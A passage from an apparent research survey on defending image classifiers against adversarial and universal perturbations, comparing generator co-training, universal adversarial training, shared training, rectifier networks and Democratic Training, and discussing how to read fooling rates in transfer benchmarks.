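| MNIST, small network | PGD | 98.7% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| MNIST, small network | Generator | 99.3% | 94.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 75.3% | 47.6% | 41.2% |
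| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Generator | 91.1% | 72.8% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | PGD | 83.5% | 67.9% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | Generator | 91.3% | 73.8% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | PGD | 66.7% | 45.5% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | Generator | 80.2% | 57.2% | 30.3% |

Co-training always gives higher clean accuracy than PGD training. Under PGD attack, co-training is more accurate only with the smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, where PGD training did poorly. With the wide version, PGD training leads by more than ten points.

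The result for transfer attacks also depends on the size of the classifier. Wang and Yu tested each network with FGSM and PGD examples from three surrogates. The worst of the six attacks reduced the smaller ResNet's accuracy to 66.7% after co-training and 55.7% after PGD training, and the wide ResNet's to 62.7% after co-training and 68.8% after PGD training. Each network was weakest against examples from a copy trained by the same method, so an attacker who can guess the training method has an advantage.

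The co-trained classifier also turned out to be vulnerable to new generators. Wang and Yu froze the smaller CIFAR-10 networks and trained several generators from scratch against each. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

| New generator's input | PGD-trained classifier | Co-trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.3% | 91.1% |
| Image, narrow generator | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Image, wide generator | 71.3% | 53.7% |
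| Random numbers | 74.1% | 85.9% |
| Class label | 70.2% | 81.5% |

The strongest new generator lowered the co-trained classifier's accuracy by 37 points and the PGD-trained classifier's by only 5, even though the PGD-trained classifier had never trained on a generator's outputs. Co-training had made its classifier robust to one generator over one training run, and the new generator exploited weaknesses that the original had missed. Testing a co-trained classifier only against its own generator would not reveal these weaknesses.

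### Generators that receive gradients

Giving the generator the classifier's gradient makes its task much easier, because it no longer has to store in its weights everything about how the classifier currently responds. Jiang and colleagues used this method and got better results than PGD training. Their attacks have an L∞ budget of 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale. Each figure they report is the worst of five runs, except the CIFAR-10 baseline, which they took from Mądry and colleagues.

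| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 20-step PGD | CIFAR-100, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | 62.7% | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| Image and gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 62.2% | 28.7% | 26.7% |
| Image and gradient, two steps | 85.4% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 31.0% | 29.8% |

The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because Jiang and colleagues trained the PGD baseline themselves. The two-step generator is 7 to 8 points ahead of that baseline and loses less than two points of clean accuracy.

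The generator had also become a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained with the two-step version had 52.7% accuracy under that generator, nearly as low as its 52.1% under 100-step PGD. The results depended on the generator's architecture, however. A smaller generator that shrank the image and enlarged it again made training less stable, and the classifier trained with its two-step version had only 20.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-100, below the PGD baseline.

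Jiang and colleagues got their highest figures by combining the gradient-fed generator with adversarial interpolation, a method that also changes the labels during training. The combination had 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. This figure needs caution because the accuracy of adversarial interpolation alone depended heavily on the attack. It was 75.3% under 20-step PGD but 61.7% under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a loss based on the margin between class scores, and it may fall further under a stronger attack.

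In *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) aimed to make generated perturbations both strong and varied. Their generator receives the image, its gradient and random noise, and improves its perturbation over several rounds. An additional loss rewards different outputs for different noise. They report greater robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under various white-box and black-box attacks.

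Baytaş and Deb list this method's CIFAR-10 accuracy as 78.9% on clean images, 39.7% under ten-step PGD and 38.4% under 100-step PGD. The small drop between the two attacks is a good sign, since the longer one finds few perturbations that the shorter one misses. They list higher accuracies for PGD training, 47.3% and 45.3%, but take the figures from separate papers, so differences between the classifiers may explain part of the gap.

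*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) replaces the generator with a recurrent network that learns how to update a perturbation at each step. The resulting classifiers were more robust than those of Jang and colleagues, and 1 to 2 points more robust than classifiers trained with ordinary PGD. The method is closer to PGD with a learned step rule than to a generator that perturbs an image in one pass, and it loses most of the speed that made generators attractive.

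### Synthesis without gradients

Baytaş and Deb tried to get similar robustness without giving the generator any gradients. Their generator maximises an optimal transport distance rather than the classification loss. This distance is the smallest total cost of moving the classifier's feature vectors for a batch of clean images onto those for the perturbed versions. The classifier minimises the same distance along with its classification loss on the perturbed images.

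They clip the perturbation to the budget instead of using tanh, which in their experience drove most values to the limit and reduced variety. The table compares a wide ResNet trained by their method with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8. For the last row, they trained a new AdvGAN generator against each classifier.

| Attack | PGD training | Robustness-via-Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 94.2% |
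| Ten-step PGD | 47.3% | 65.2% |
| 20-step PGD | 45.9% | 57.5% |
| 100-step PGD | 45.3% | 48.6% |
| 100-step Carlini–Wagner | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| New AdvGAN generator | 85.0% | 72.4% |

Under ten-step PGD, the generator-trained network is 18 points more accurate than the PGD-trained network. Its lead shrinks to 3 points at 100 steps, and it trails by 19 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Between 20 and 100 steps, the PGD-trained network's accuracy hardly changes, while the generator-trained network loses another 9 points. The generator-trained network's high accuracy under short attacks therefore overstates its robustness.

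The method looks better on the other two datasets under the 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack, with 38.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 46.3% on SVHN, compared with 22.9% and 41.6% for PGD training. But the PGD-trained network was more accurate under a new AdvGAN generator on all three datasets, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, 5.4 on SVHN and 12.5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, an AdvGAN generator trained on an undefended network reduced accuracy to 52.2%, while one trained directly on the defended network reduced it to 54.5%. The transfer attack was therefore slightly stronger than the white-box attack, which is a possible sign of gradient masking.

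Most of the measured robustness comes from the term added to the classifier's loss. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 57.5% on CIFAR-10 and 60.5% on SVHN with the full method, but only 24.6% and 6.7% without the term. The term resembles the one in adversarial logit pairing, which also looked much stronger under short attacks than under long ones.

### From small images to ImageNet

None of these co-training experiments uses ImageNet. Lee and colleagues used only the CIFAR datasets, as did Jiang and colleagues, while Baytaş and Deb also used SVHN. Wang and Yu named ImageNet as future work. The largest classification task in these tests of generated perturbations is TinyImageNet, which Ding and colleagues used with fixed attacks.

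GAP and NAG show that a generator can attack classifiers on full ImageNet, but it is less certain that training the generator and classifier together would remain stable. Wang and Yu's generator needed several updates for each classifier update even with ten classes and 32-by-32-pixel images. Baytaş and Deb expected datasets with many classes to need longer training, because their method compares clean and perturbed images within one batch. They trained for 300,000 iterations on CIFAR-100 and 179,000 on CIFAR-10. Their batch size was 64, so a batch could include at most 64 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

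### Generated training images

A perturbation generator is used to find errors near the images already in a dataset, while an image generator supplies new images to train on. Adversarially trained networks often withstand attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones, and more training images can narrow this gap. Liu and Hsieh, in *Rob-GAN*, found that during PGD training on CIFAR-10, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels stayed small on training images but kept growing on test images. They therefore trained a GAN to produce new labelled images, and used PGD to perturb both these and the real ones in the final stage of the classifier's training.

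Liu and Hsieh tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. They chose a subset partly because they believed PGD training could not scale to all 1,000 classes, a belief that Xie and colleagues and others have since disproved. They scale pixels from −1 to 1, so the table gives their L∞ budgets converted to the 0 to 255 scale.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD |
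|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 81.5% | 10.2 | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD and generated images | 81.1% | 10.2 | 30.3% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | PGD | 20.1% | 3.8 | 8.3% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | PGD and generated images | 32.4% | 3.8 | 13.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adding the generated images to training raised accuracy under attack by nearly 7 points with almost no change in clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the gain came mostly from better accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under attack in PGD-trained networks was about 41% of clean accuracy without the generated images and 42% with them, so attacks were still almost as likely to overturn a correct prediction. Both ImageNet classifiers are also very inaccurate on clean images, so the experiment is a poor guide to full-scale training.

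## Training against universal perturbations

A universal perturbation has to work on every image, so it is easier to train against than perturbations computed for each image separately. Universal adversarial training preserves most of a classifier's accuracy under universal attack at an L∞ budget of 10 (budgets in this section are on the 0 to 255 scale), where ImageNet classifiers still do badly under per-image attack. This training works only if the perturbation keeps changing along with the classifier.

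### The iterative attack and a faster version

The original attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds one perturbation, δ, by going through a set of images in turn:

1. Start with δ at zero.
2. Add δ to the next image. If the predicted label changes, go on to the image after it.
3. If the label stays the same, use DeepFool, a per-image attack, to find the smallest extra change that moves the perturbed image into another class.
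4. Add this change to δ and project the result back into the budget.
5. After each pass through the images, measure the fooling rate on them. Stop when it exceeds a target, such as 80%.

The attack usually needs several passes over the images, because a change that fools one image can undo the effect on another. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of validation images. Shuffling the images gives a different pattern each time. The patterns look alike but are nearly orthogonal, with a normalised inner product of at most 0.1 between any two.

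DeepFool makes the attack slow, since it runs a separate search for each image that δ does not yet fool. Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with ordinary stochastic gradient steps. Their attack takes a small batch of images, moves δ in the direction that raises the average loss on the batch, and projects it back into the budget. It maximises a capped loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\big\{L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),\ \beta\big\}$$

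The cap β keeps a few images from dominating the average loss, which they could otherwise do because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one pattern raises the loss to 60 on one image in ten and leaves the other nine at 0.5, while a second pattern raises all ten to 4. Without a cap, the first pattern has the higher average, 6.45 against 4, although it probably fools only one image. With a cap of 9, its average falls to 1.35 and the attack selects the second pattern. On Inception-v3, the attack was stronger with a cap of 9 than with none.

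Shafahi and colleagues gave both attacks the same 5,000 images, ten passes and an L∞ budget of 10:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under iterative attack | Under gradient attack | Time, iterative | Time, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% | 9,856 s | 482 s |
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% | 6,076 s | 953 s |

The gradient attack was 20 times as fast on Inception-v1 and 6 times as fast on VGG-16, and it was more effective against both. Using only the sign of the gradient strengthens the attack. On a CIFAR-10 network at L∞ 8, sign steps reduced accuracy to 13.8%, while plain gradient steps reduced it to 42.6%.

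### Fine-tuning on a fixed set

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried the simplest defence, training on the perturbations themselves. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network VGG-F and trained it for five more epochs, adding one of the ten at random to each training image with probability one half. They then computed a new perturbation for the retrained network. Its fooling rate at L∞ 10 was 76.2%, compared with 93.7% for the original network.

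After a second round of the procedure, using ten new perturbations computed for the retrained network, the fooling rate rose from 76.2% to 80.0%. Further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) suggests that the network overfits to perturbations that stay the same while its weights change. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* gives a similar explanation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had tried to limit overfitting by scaling each perturbation to the smallest size that fooled the network on a given image, but this evidently was not enough. The second round also left out the first ten perturbations, so the network may have lost some of its resistance to them.

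### Fictitious play

One remedy is to keep every past perturbation in the training data. *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) treats training as a game between a classifier and an attacker. It uses fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works against all earlier classifiers, and the classifier trains on all earlier perturbations. Storing the perturbations takes little memory because each is the size of one image.

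Storing the classifiers is harder. In the exact method, the defender keeps all of them and picks one at random for each prediction. Pérolat and colleagues instead train a single network on the average of the losses that the separate classifiers would have minimised. This gives old perturbations much more weight than new ones. By their formula, in the tenth round the clean images have 36% of the weight, the first perturbation 18% and the newest less than 1%. The newest perturbation is fitted to the network's current weaknesses, so giving it so little weight may slow the defence down.

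In each round, Pérolat and colleagues measured accuracy under a perturbation that the network had not yet trained on. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations of L∞ norm 8, this accuracy almost matched clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of L∞ norm 16, fictitious play made the network robust, while per-image adversarial training did not.

They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 24 and 5,000 training steps between perturbations. They conclude that the method scales to large datasets, but present the ImageNet accuracies only as curves, without values. The budget is also 2.4 times the usual L∞ budget of 10, so the result does not show how the network would perform at the usual budget.

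### Universal adversarial training

Finding a new perturbation from scratch in each round is expensive. Shafahi and colleagues keep one perturbation throughout training and improve it a little with every batch. The objective is the min-max problem of ordinary adversarial training with a single δ for all images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

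For each batch, the method adds the current δ to the images and updates the network's weights. It then computes the average gradient of the loss with respect to δ, moves every value of δ by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips it to the budget. If δ starts at zero and ε is 10, each value can only be −10, 0 or 10. A value at 10 stays there while the gradient remains positive, but two negative gradients in a row take it to 0 and then to −10, so the perturbation can change completely within two batches.

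This takes two forward-backward passes per batch, twice as many as ordinary training. A variant reduces the computation by calculating both gradients in one pass, an approach that Shafahi and colleagues later developed into free adversarial training.

They trained AlexNet on ImageNet both ways and then attacked each network with new universal perturbations at L∞ 10:

| AlexNet training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
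|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal adversarial training | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Low-cost version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

The full method lowers clean accuracy by 6.9 points and raises accuracy under attack by 38 points. The low-compute version loses a third of the accuracy under attack and is also slightly less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8, the loss was smaller, with the low-compute version reaching 86.1% under attack and the full one 91.8%.

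A ResNet-101 did much better than AlexNet. Its accuracy under universal attack was 7.23% after ordinary training and 74.43% after universal adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues don't give the network's clean accuracy after either kind of training, so it is unknown how much clean accuracy the defence sacrifices.

Mummadi and colleagues question whether a perturbation that changes by one step per batch can keep up with the network's changing weights. The new attacks on AlexNet and ResNet-101 offer some reassurance, because Shafahi and colleagues computed them after training, when the weights were fixed. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* describes a later extension that keeps a separate perturbation for each class, and reports that this greatly improves robustness and protects the classes more evenly.

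### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues compute new perturbations for every batch but share each one among several images. They split a batch of d images into groups of s, which they call heaps, and run PGD with one perturbation per heap, using the gradient averaged over the heap's images. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary per-image adversarial training, while s = d makes the whole batch share one perturbation.

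Larger heaps make the attack weaker, because one pattern has to serve more images. If R₍ₛ₎ is the average loss under the best perturbations for heaps of size s, and each larger heap combines two smaller ones, then:

$$R_{\text{per-image}}=R_{(1)}\ \ge\ R_{(2)}\ \ge\ R_{(4)}\ \ge\ \dots\ \ge\ R_{(d)}\ \ge\ R_{\text{universal}}$$

When a heap is split in two, both halves can still use the original heap's perturbation, so splitting never lowers the highest loss an attack can reach. Per-image training therefore protects the network against stronger attacks than universal perturbations, but it lowers clean accuracy. Training with a larger heap size s matches universal perturbations more closely and takes about as long, since PGD still computes one gradient per image.

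Mummadi and colleagues also cap the loss on each image at about 1.6. Pushing the probability of the correct class below 20% then doesn't raise the loss any further, so the attack does better by targeting other images in the heap.

They tested the method on 200 ImageNet classes at full resolution, with a wide ResNet-50 and a five-step attack. To measure robustness, they searched for the smallest L∞ budget at which a universal perturbation caused 75% error. It was 8.4 for the undefended network, which had 77.6% clean accuracy. The table shows networks trained only on perturbed images:

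| Training budget (L∞) | Per-image: clean accuracy | Per-image: budget for 75% error | Heaps of 32: clean accuracy | Heaps of 32: budget for 75% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.8% | 20.2 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| 4 | 71.8% | 23.9 | 76.4% | 17.4 |
| 6 | 67.8% | 24.9 | 75.2% | 19.7 |
| 10 | 63.5% | 27.9 | 72.7% | 25.6 |
| 14 | 60.4% | 30.1 | 70.0% | 28.9 |

At the same training budget, per-image training gives more robustness but less clean accuracy than shared training, so a fair comparison holds clean accuracy fixed. At about 75% clean accuracy, the two methods are about equally robust. Per-image training at L∞ 2 withstands a budget of 20.2, and shared training at L∞ 6 withstands 19.7. Shared training compares better at lower clean accuracies. The shared network trained at L∞ 14 has 2.2 points more clean accuracy than the per-image network trained at L∞ 6, and it withstands a budget of 28.9,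 compared with 24.9 for the per-image network.

These numbers are somewhat noisy. When half of the loss came from clean images, the perturbation budget needed to reach 75% error sometimes fell as the training budget rose. For example, it fell from 23.9 to 13.9 when the budget for per-image training rose from L∞ 6 to 10.

In Mummadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, an epoch took 189 seconds with shared training, 3,118 with fine-tuning on fixed sets of perturbations, and 3,840 with fictitious play. Both older defences were also less robust at the same clean accuracy. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* states that shared training takes 20 times as much computation as ordinary training, but the five attack steps used on ImageNet imply only about six times as much.

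### The rectifying network

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. In *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) place a small network, the perturbation rectifying network, in front of the classifier. They keep the classifier's weights fixed and train the rectifying network until the classifier gives a perturbed image the same label as its clean version. A separate detector examines what the rectifying network removed from an image. The classifier receives the rectified image if the detector finds signs of a perturbation, and the original image otherwise.

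Training the rectifier requires many perturbations, and the iterative attack is too slow to generate them all. For each network and norm, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 real perturbations, set aside five for testing, and added synthetic ones to the other 20 to make a training set of 250. To make a synthetic perturbation with an L∞ norm of 10, they started from zero and added randomly chosen real perturbations, each scaled by a random amount, until the norm reached 10. They kept the result if its L2 norm was comparable to that of the real ones. Synthetic perturbations fool the classifier less often than real ones, but adding them made the rectifier train faster and work better.

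The headline result is a defence rate of up to 97.5%. This rate is the defended classifier's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, divided by the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images. Because half the images are clean, even an undefended GoogLeNet scores 69.1%, according to *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2020). At L∞ 10 the defence raises GoogLeNet's score to 96.4%. If the defence doesn't change accuracy on clean images, accuracy on perturbed images is about 93% of clean accuracy, which is still a strong result.

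The protection is narrow, however. When Mopuri and colleagues attacked a defended GoogLeNet with universal perturbations made by their own method, the rectifier did worse than several simple image transformations. The protection also weakens at larger perturbation budgets. Borkar and colleagues found that CaffeNet with the rectifier and detector scored 95.2% at an L∞ budget of 10, but 60.4% at 15, where the undefended network scored 54.3%.

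A more serious objection is that an attacker who knows about the defence can compute gradients through both the rectifier and the classifier, which together form one larger network. Akhtar and colleagues concede this in a footnote and advise keeping the rectifier secret, though they expect the detector to catch stronger perturbations more easily. Borkar and colleagues ran the attack on CaffeNet with an L∞ norm of 10 and reached a fooling rate of 87%, close to the roughly 90% for the undefended network. They appear to have attacked the rectifier without its detector, so the claim about detection remains untested.

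Borkar and colleagues' own defence works inside the classifier. It ranks the filters in a layer by the sum of their absolute weights, because this sum limits how much a perturbation can change a filter's output. It then trains small units to repair the outputs of the half with the largest sums. After Borkar and colleagues also trained these units on attacks against the defence, an informed attacker could reach a fooling rate of only 42% on CaffeNet, even with 600 passes through the attack images.

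### Democratic Training

Most of these defences need a supply of universal perturbations. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, avoid computing any by training against a side effect that targeted universal perturbations have inside the network. They turn the activations of a layer into proportions p that add up to 1, and compute their entropy:

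$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Entropy is high when many neurons share the activity and low when a few dominate. Clean and perturbed images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deepest layers perturbed images had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. In one test on ResNet-50, entropy was about 7.1 for clean images and 5.6 for perturbed ones. If the logarithm is natural, these values correspond to about 1,200 and fewer than 300 equally active neurons.

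Mummadi and colleagues had similarly found that their undefended ImageNet network gave nearly all perturbed images the same wrong label, even though the attack was untargeted. The errors of their adversarially trained networks were spread over many labels.

Democratic Training fine-tunes a trained network on at most 5% of the training images. For each batch, it perturbs the clean images within the budget to lower the entropy of a deep layer, using several gradient steps. The network then trains on both the clean and the perturbed images with their correct labels. The method is therefore a form of per-image adversarial training in which the attack lowers entropy instead of raising the classification loss. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 took eight minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU.

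The table shows averages over eight target classes at L∞ 10. The "before" and "after" columns use the same perturbations, built on the original networks. For the last column, Sun and colleagues ran the attack again on the repaired networks.

| Network | Targeted success before | After | After, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19 | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |

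The fall from 71.4% to 0.2% on ResNet-50 therefore measures resistance to an attacker who does not know that the network has changed. For an attacker who knows, 11.5% is a better estimate. A universal version of PGD did slightly better, at 16.5%.

GAP, the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues, was much less successful. When it was trained on the original ResNet-50, its perturbations had a targeted success rate of 51.2% on that network and 0.2% on the repaired one. When Sun and colleagues trained it on the repaired network, the rate on that network was still only 1.1%.

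The targeted success rate understates the remaining damage. Under the new attack with 11.5% success, the repaired ResNet-50 classified 48.0% of images correctly, compared with about 71% of clean images. Most of the images that the attack caused the network to misclassify must have received labels other than the target. In a test with untargeted perturbations built on the original network, the repair lowered the fooling rate from 93.9% to 26.7% on ResNet-50, but only from 94.3% to 55.9% on VGG-19. Sun and colleagues note that untargeted perturbations do not lower entropy as clearly as targeted ones, which would explain the weaker protection.

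They also tried an attack that searches for a targeted perturbation while keeping entropy high. Its success rate on the repaired ResNet-50 never exceeded 0.1%. But they appear to have built these perturbations, like the earlier ones, on the original network, so the test does not cover an attacker who both knows the method and has the repaired weights.

### Whether per-image training is enough

A model that resists every per-image perturbation within a budget also resists every universal perturbation within that budget, but this is of little use on ImageNet at L∞ 10. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that no ImageNet model could withstand untargeted per-image attacks of that size. Newer models have only partly improved on this, as Singh and colleagues' results at L∞ 8 show.

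Measured accuracy under universal attack is much higher than the guarantee implies. Shafahi and colleagues compared several kinds of training on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Universal attack | 20-step per-image PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-image, seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

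Universal attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only about one point, while per-image PGD halves it. Universal training does better in the first two columns because it loses less clean accuracy. It also provides some resistance to per-image attacks, but far less than PGD training does.

On full ImageNet, Borkar and colleagues tested ResNet-152 networks at L∞ 10 with universal perturbations computed from each defended network's own gradients. Accuracy was 63.5% after per-image adversarial training and 64.1% with feature denoising added, compared with 27.0% for an undefended network. The two defended networks are probably the ones Xie and colleagues trained at L∞ 16, with clean accuracies of 62.3% and 65.3%. If so, the universal attack barely lowered their accuracy, and nearly all of their drop from the undefended network's 79% clean accuracy came from the training.

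Borkar and colleagues' own defence did better in the same test, at 73.1%. They also list 72.7% for shared adversarial training, but this is probably not an accuracy under attack, because it matches the clean accuracy of Mummadi and colleagues' network on 200 classes.

Per-image training at a much smaller budget also helps. Mummadi and colleagues found that training at L∞ 2 raised the universal perturbation budget needed for 75% error from 8.4 to 20.2 and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. Accuracy at L∞ 10 therefore stayed above 25% under their attack, but this result doesn't show how far above. Pérolat and colleagues found no benefit from per-image training on CIFAR-10 at L∞ 16, which they attributed to the large budget. Mummadi and colleagues found a benefit on the same dataset at training budgets from 2 to 26, so the training setup may explain the failure more than the budget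 does.

Mummadi and colleagues suggest why the two kinds of robustness differ. A per-image perturbation can weaken existing features, such as an object's edges, as well as add features of another class. A universal perturbation can only add features, because it cannot erase edges whose positions vary from image to image. They saw the difference most clearly in a task where the network labels every pixel of a street scene. A universal perturbation needed an L∞ size of about 112 to impose a chosen false scene after shared training, and 63 after per-image training. The order reversed for per-image perturbations, which needed only about 6 after shared training and 11 after per-image training.

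## What a low fooling rate shows about a defence

A low fooling rate shows that one attack, at one budget, left most of a classifier's predictions unchanged. The defence may be the reason, or the attack may have been too weak to test it. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the attack uses a generator, because its strength depends on which network it was trained against and how well the training went. Budgets in this section are on the 0 to 255 scale unless another scale is given.

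### Four tests, from weak to strong

| Test | What the attacker uses | What a low fooling rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Generator from the defence's own training | Patterns the classifier has already seen | The classifier learned to ignore those patterns |
| Generator trained on another model | The weights of a surrogate | The surrogate's weaknesses do not carry over |
| Generator retrained on the defended model | The defended model's weights, during training | This generator design found no effective perturbations |
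| Per-image attacks with full access | The defended model's weights, for every image | These searches found few vulnerable images |

Testing a classifier on the kind of perturbations it trained on is close to testing it on its training data. This test is mainly useful for detecting failure, since a classifier that errs on those perturbations has not learned to handle even them. A low fooling rate on it is little evidence of robustness to other attacks. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained on images from one stage of a generator still missed many images from another stage.

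Perturbations from a generator trained on another model are at least new to the classifier, but they can fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. In the tests by Nakka and Alahi, GAP trained on VGG-16 fooled seven undefended transformers on only 16.0% of images. In a more extreme case from the transfer-attack benchmark by Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate left an ordinary vision transformer with an error rate of 7.5%. The error rate was 100% when an attack used the vision transformer itself as the surrogate.

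Retraining the generator on the defended model rules out the possibility that the fooling rate is low only because the generator was trained on a different model. The training steps stay the same, but the fixed classifier is now the defended one, along with any denoiser or detector in the defence. Few researchers have done this on ImageNet. *CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes entries to an attack-and-defence competition, comes close with a generator built on an ensemble that included the adversarially trained IncRes-v2-ens. Sun and colleagues did retrain GAP on their repaired ResNet-50, but it did far worse than a universal version of PGD, so even a retrained generator can miss much of what another attack finds.

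Per-image attacks with full access are the hardest of the four tests, because the attacker can search again on any image where the first attempt fails. For example, Wang and Yu's co-trained CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 91.1% on clean images, 66.7% under the strongest transfer attack, 53.7% under the strongest new generator and 44.3% under ten-step PGD.

An attack with full access to the classifier can do less damage than a transferred one if it is far from the best possible attack. In the same study, the PGD-trained classifier kept 70.2% accuracy against the strongest new generator, which had full access, but only 55.7% against the strongest transfer attack, which used examples from gradient attacks. Testing with a retrained generator therefore does not replace a transfer test.

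### The 2026 transfer benchmark

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for more than a hundred transfer attacks, all tested on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style images and the same target models, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. Their table gives success rates, meaning the share of adversarial examples that the target labels wrongly. It covers an ordinary Inception-v3 and four defences: an adversarially trained model, randomised smoothing (which takes a vote over noisy copies of the image), HGD (a network trained to remove perturbations) and DiffPure (which cleans the image with a diffusion model).

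| Attack | Inception-v3 | Adversarial training | Smoothing | HGD | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 17.7% | 39.7% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| FGSM | 32.8% | 40.0% | 26.8% | 8.8% | 15.8% |
| ADA, a generator | 75.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% | 1.4% | 26.3% |
| LTP, a generator | 98.8% | 41.1% | 29.4% | 97.3% | 26.0% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 60.9% | 69.4% | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 95.0% | 70.8% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 75.3% |

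LTP, the generator that disturbs a middle layer's features, has a fooling rate of 98.8% on Inception-v3 and 41.1% on the adversarially trained model. FGSM and I-FGSM, which are weak on Inception-v3, also score about 40% on the adversarially trained model. The attacks' fooling rates differ by as much as 81 points on Inception-v3 but by less than two on the adversarially trained model, which suggests that most of that model's errors have little to do with the attack.

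### Clean errors in the 41.1%

These success rates include clean errors that the attack leaves in place, so working out what LTP added requires the clean error of the adversarially trained model. The benchmark does not report it, but cites Wong and colleagues as the source of the model. Their two ImageNet classifiers have these results on the validation set:

| Training budget | Clean error | 41.1% minus clean error |
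|---|---|---|
| L∞ 2 | 39.1% | 2.0 points |
| L∞ 4 | 44.6% | −3.5 points |

If the benchmark used the first classifier and its clean error is the same on the benchmark's images, LTP caused a net 2.0 points of the 41.1%, or about 3% of the images that the classifier originally got right. The same calculation for the second classifier gives a negative number, which would mean that LTP corrected more mistakes than it caused, and that is unlikely at four times the training budget.

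Neither subtraction is exact, because the benchmark's images seem to be easier than the validation set. Even under I-FGSM, Inception-v3 had an error of 17.7% on them, less than the 22.0% that Tramèr and colleagues measured for an Inception-v3 on clean validation images. The defended model's clean error on these 1,000 images may therefore be lower than in the table, which would make LTP's share of the error larger. At a clean error of 30%, for example, LTP would have caused 11 percentage points of the error.

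But in that case, FGSM and I-FGSM would have caused about 10 points each. Whatever the clean error is, LTP beat FGSM by 11 images out of 1,000 and the weakest generator, ADA, by 27. The safest conclusion from the 41.1% is that LTP was hardly better against this model than FGSM, which takes one gradient step on a surrogate.

We can also infer very little from this result about the label-change fooling rate. With a clean error of 39.1% and an error under attack of 41.1%, the bounds between the measures allow any fooling rate from 2.0% to 80.2%.

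Targeted attacks give a cleaner comparison, since a model that misclassifies an image will rarely output the attacker's target class by chance. M3D, the best of the benchmark's targeted generators, made Inception-v3 output the target class for 59.0% of images, but made the adversarially trained model do so for only 0.2%. Of the other targeted attacks, only OPS exceeded 0.3% on that model, at 45.2%. OPS scored below 45.2% on every ordinary network except its surrogate, so that figure may count all misclassifications instead of only those into the target class.

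### What DRA adds

DRA fools the adversarially trained model on 70.8% of images, also without access to its weights. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients point away from the natural images of a class, then attacks it. The resulting perturbations should depend less on features specific to one network.

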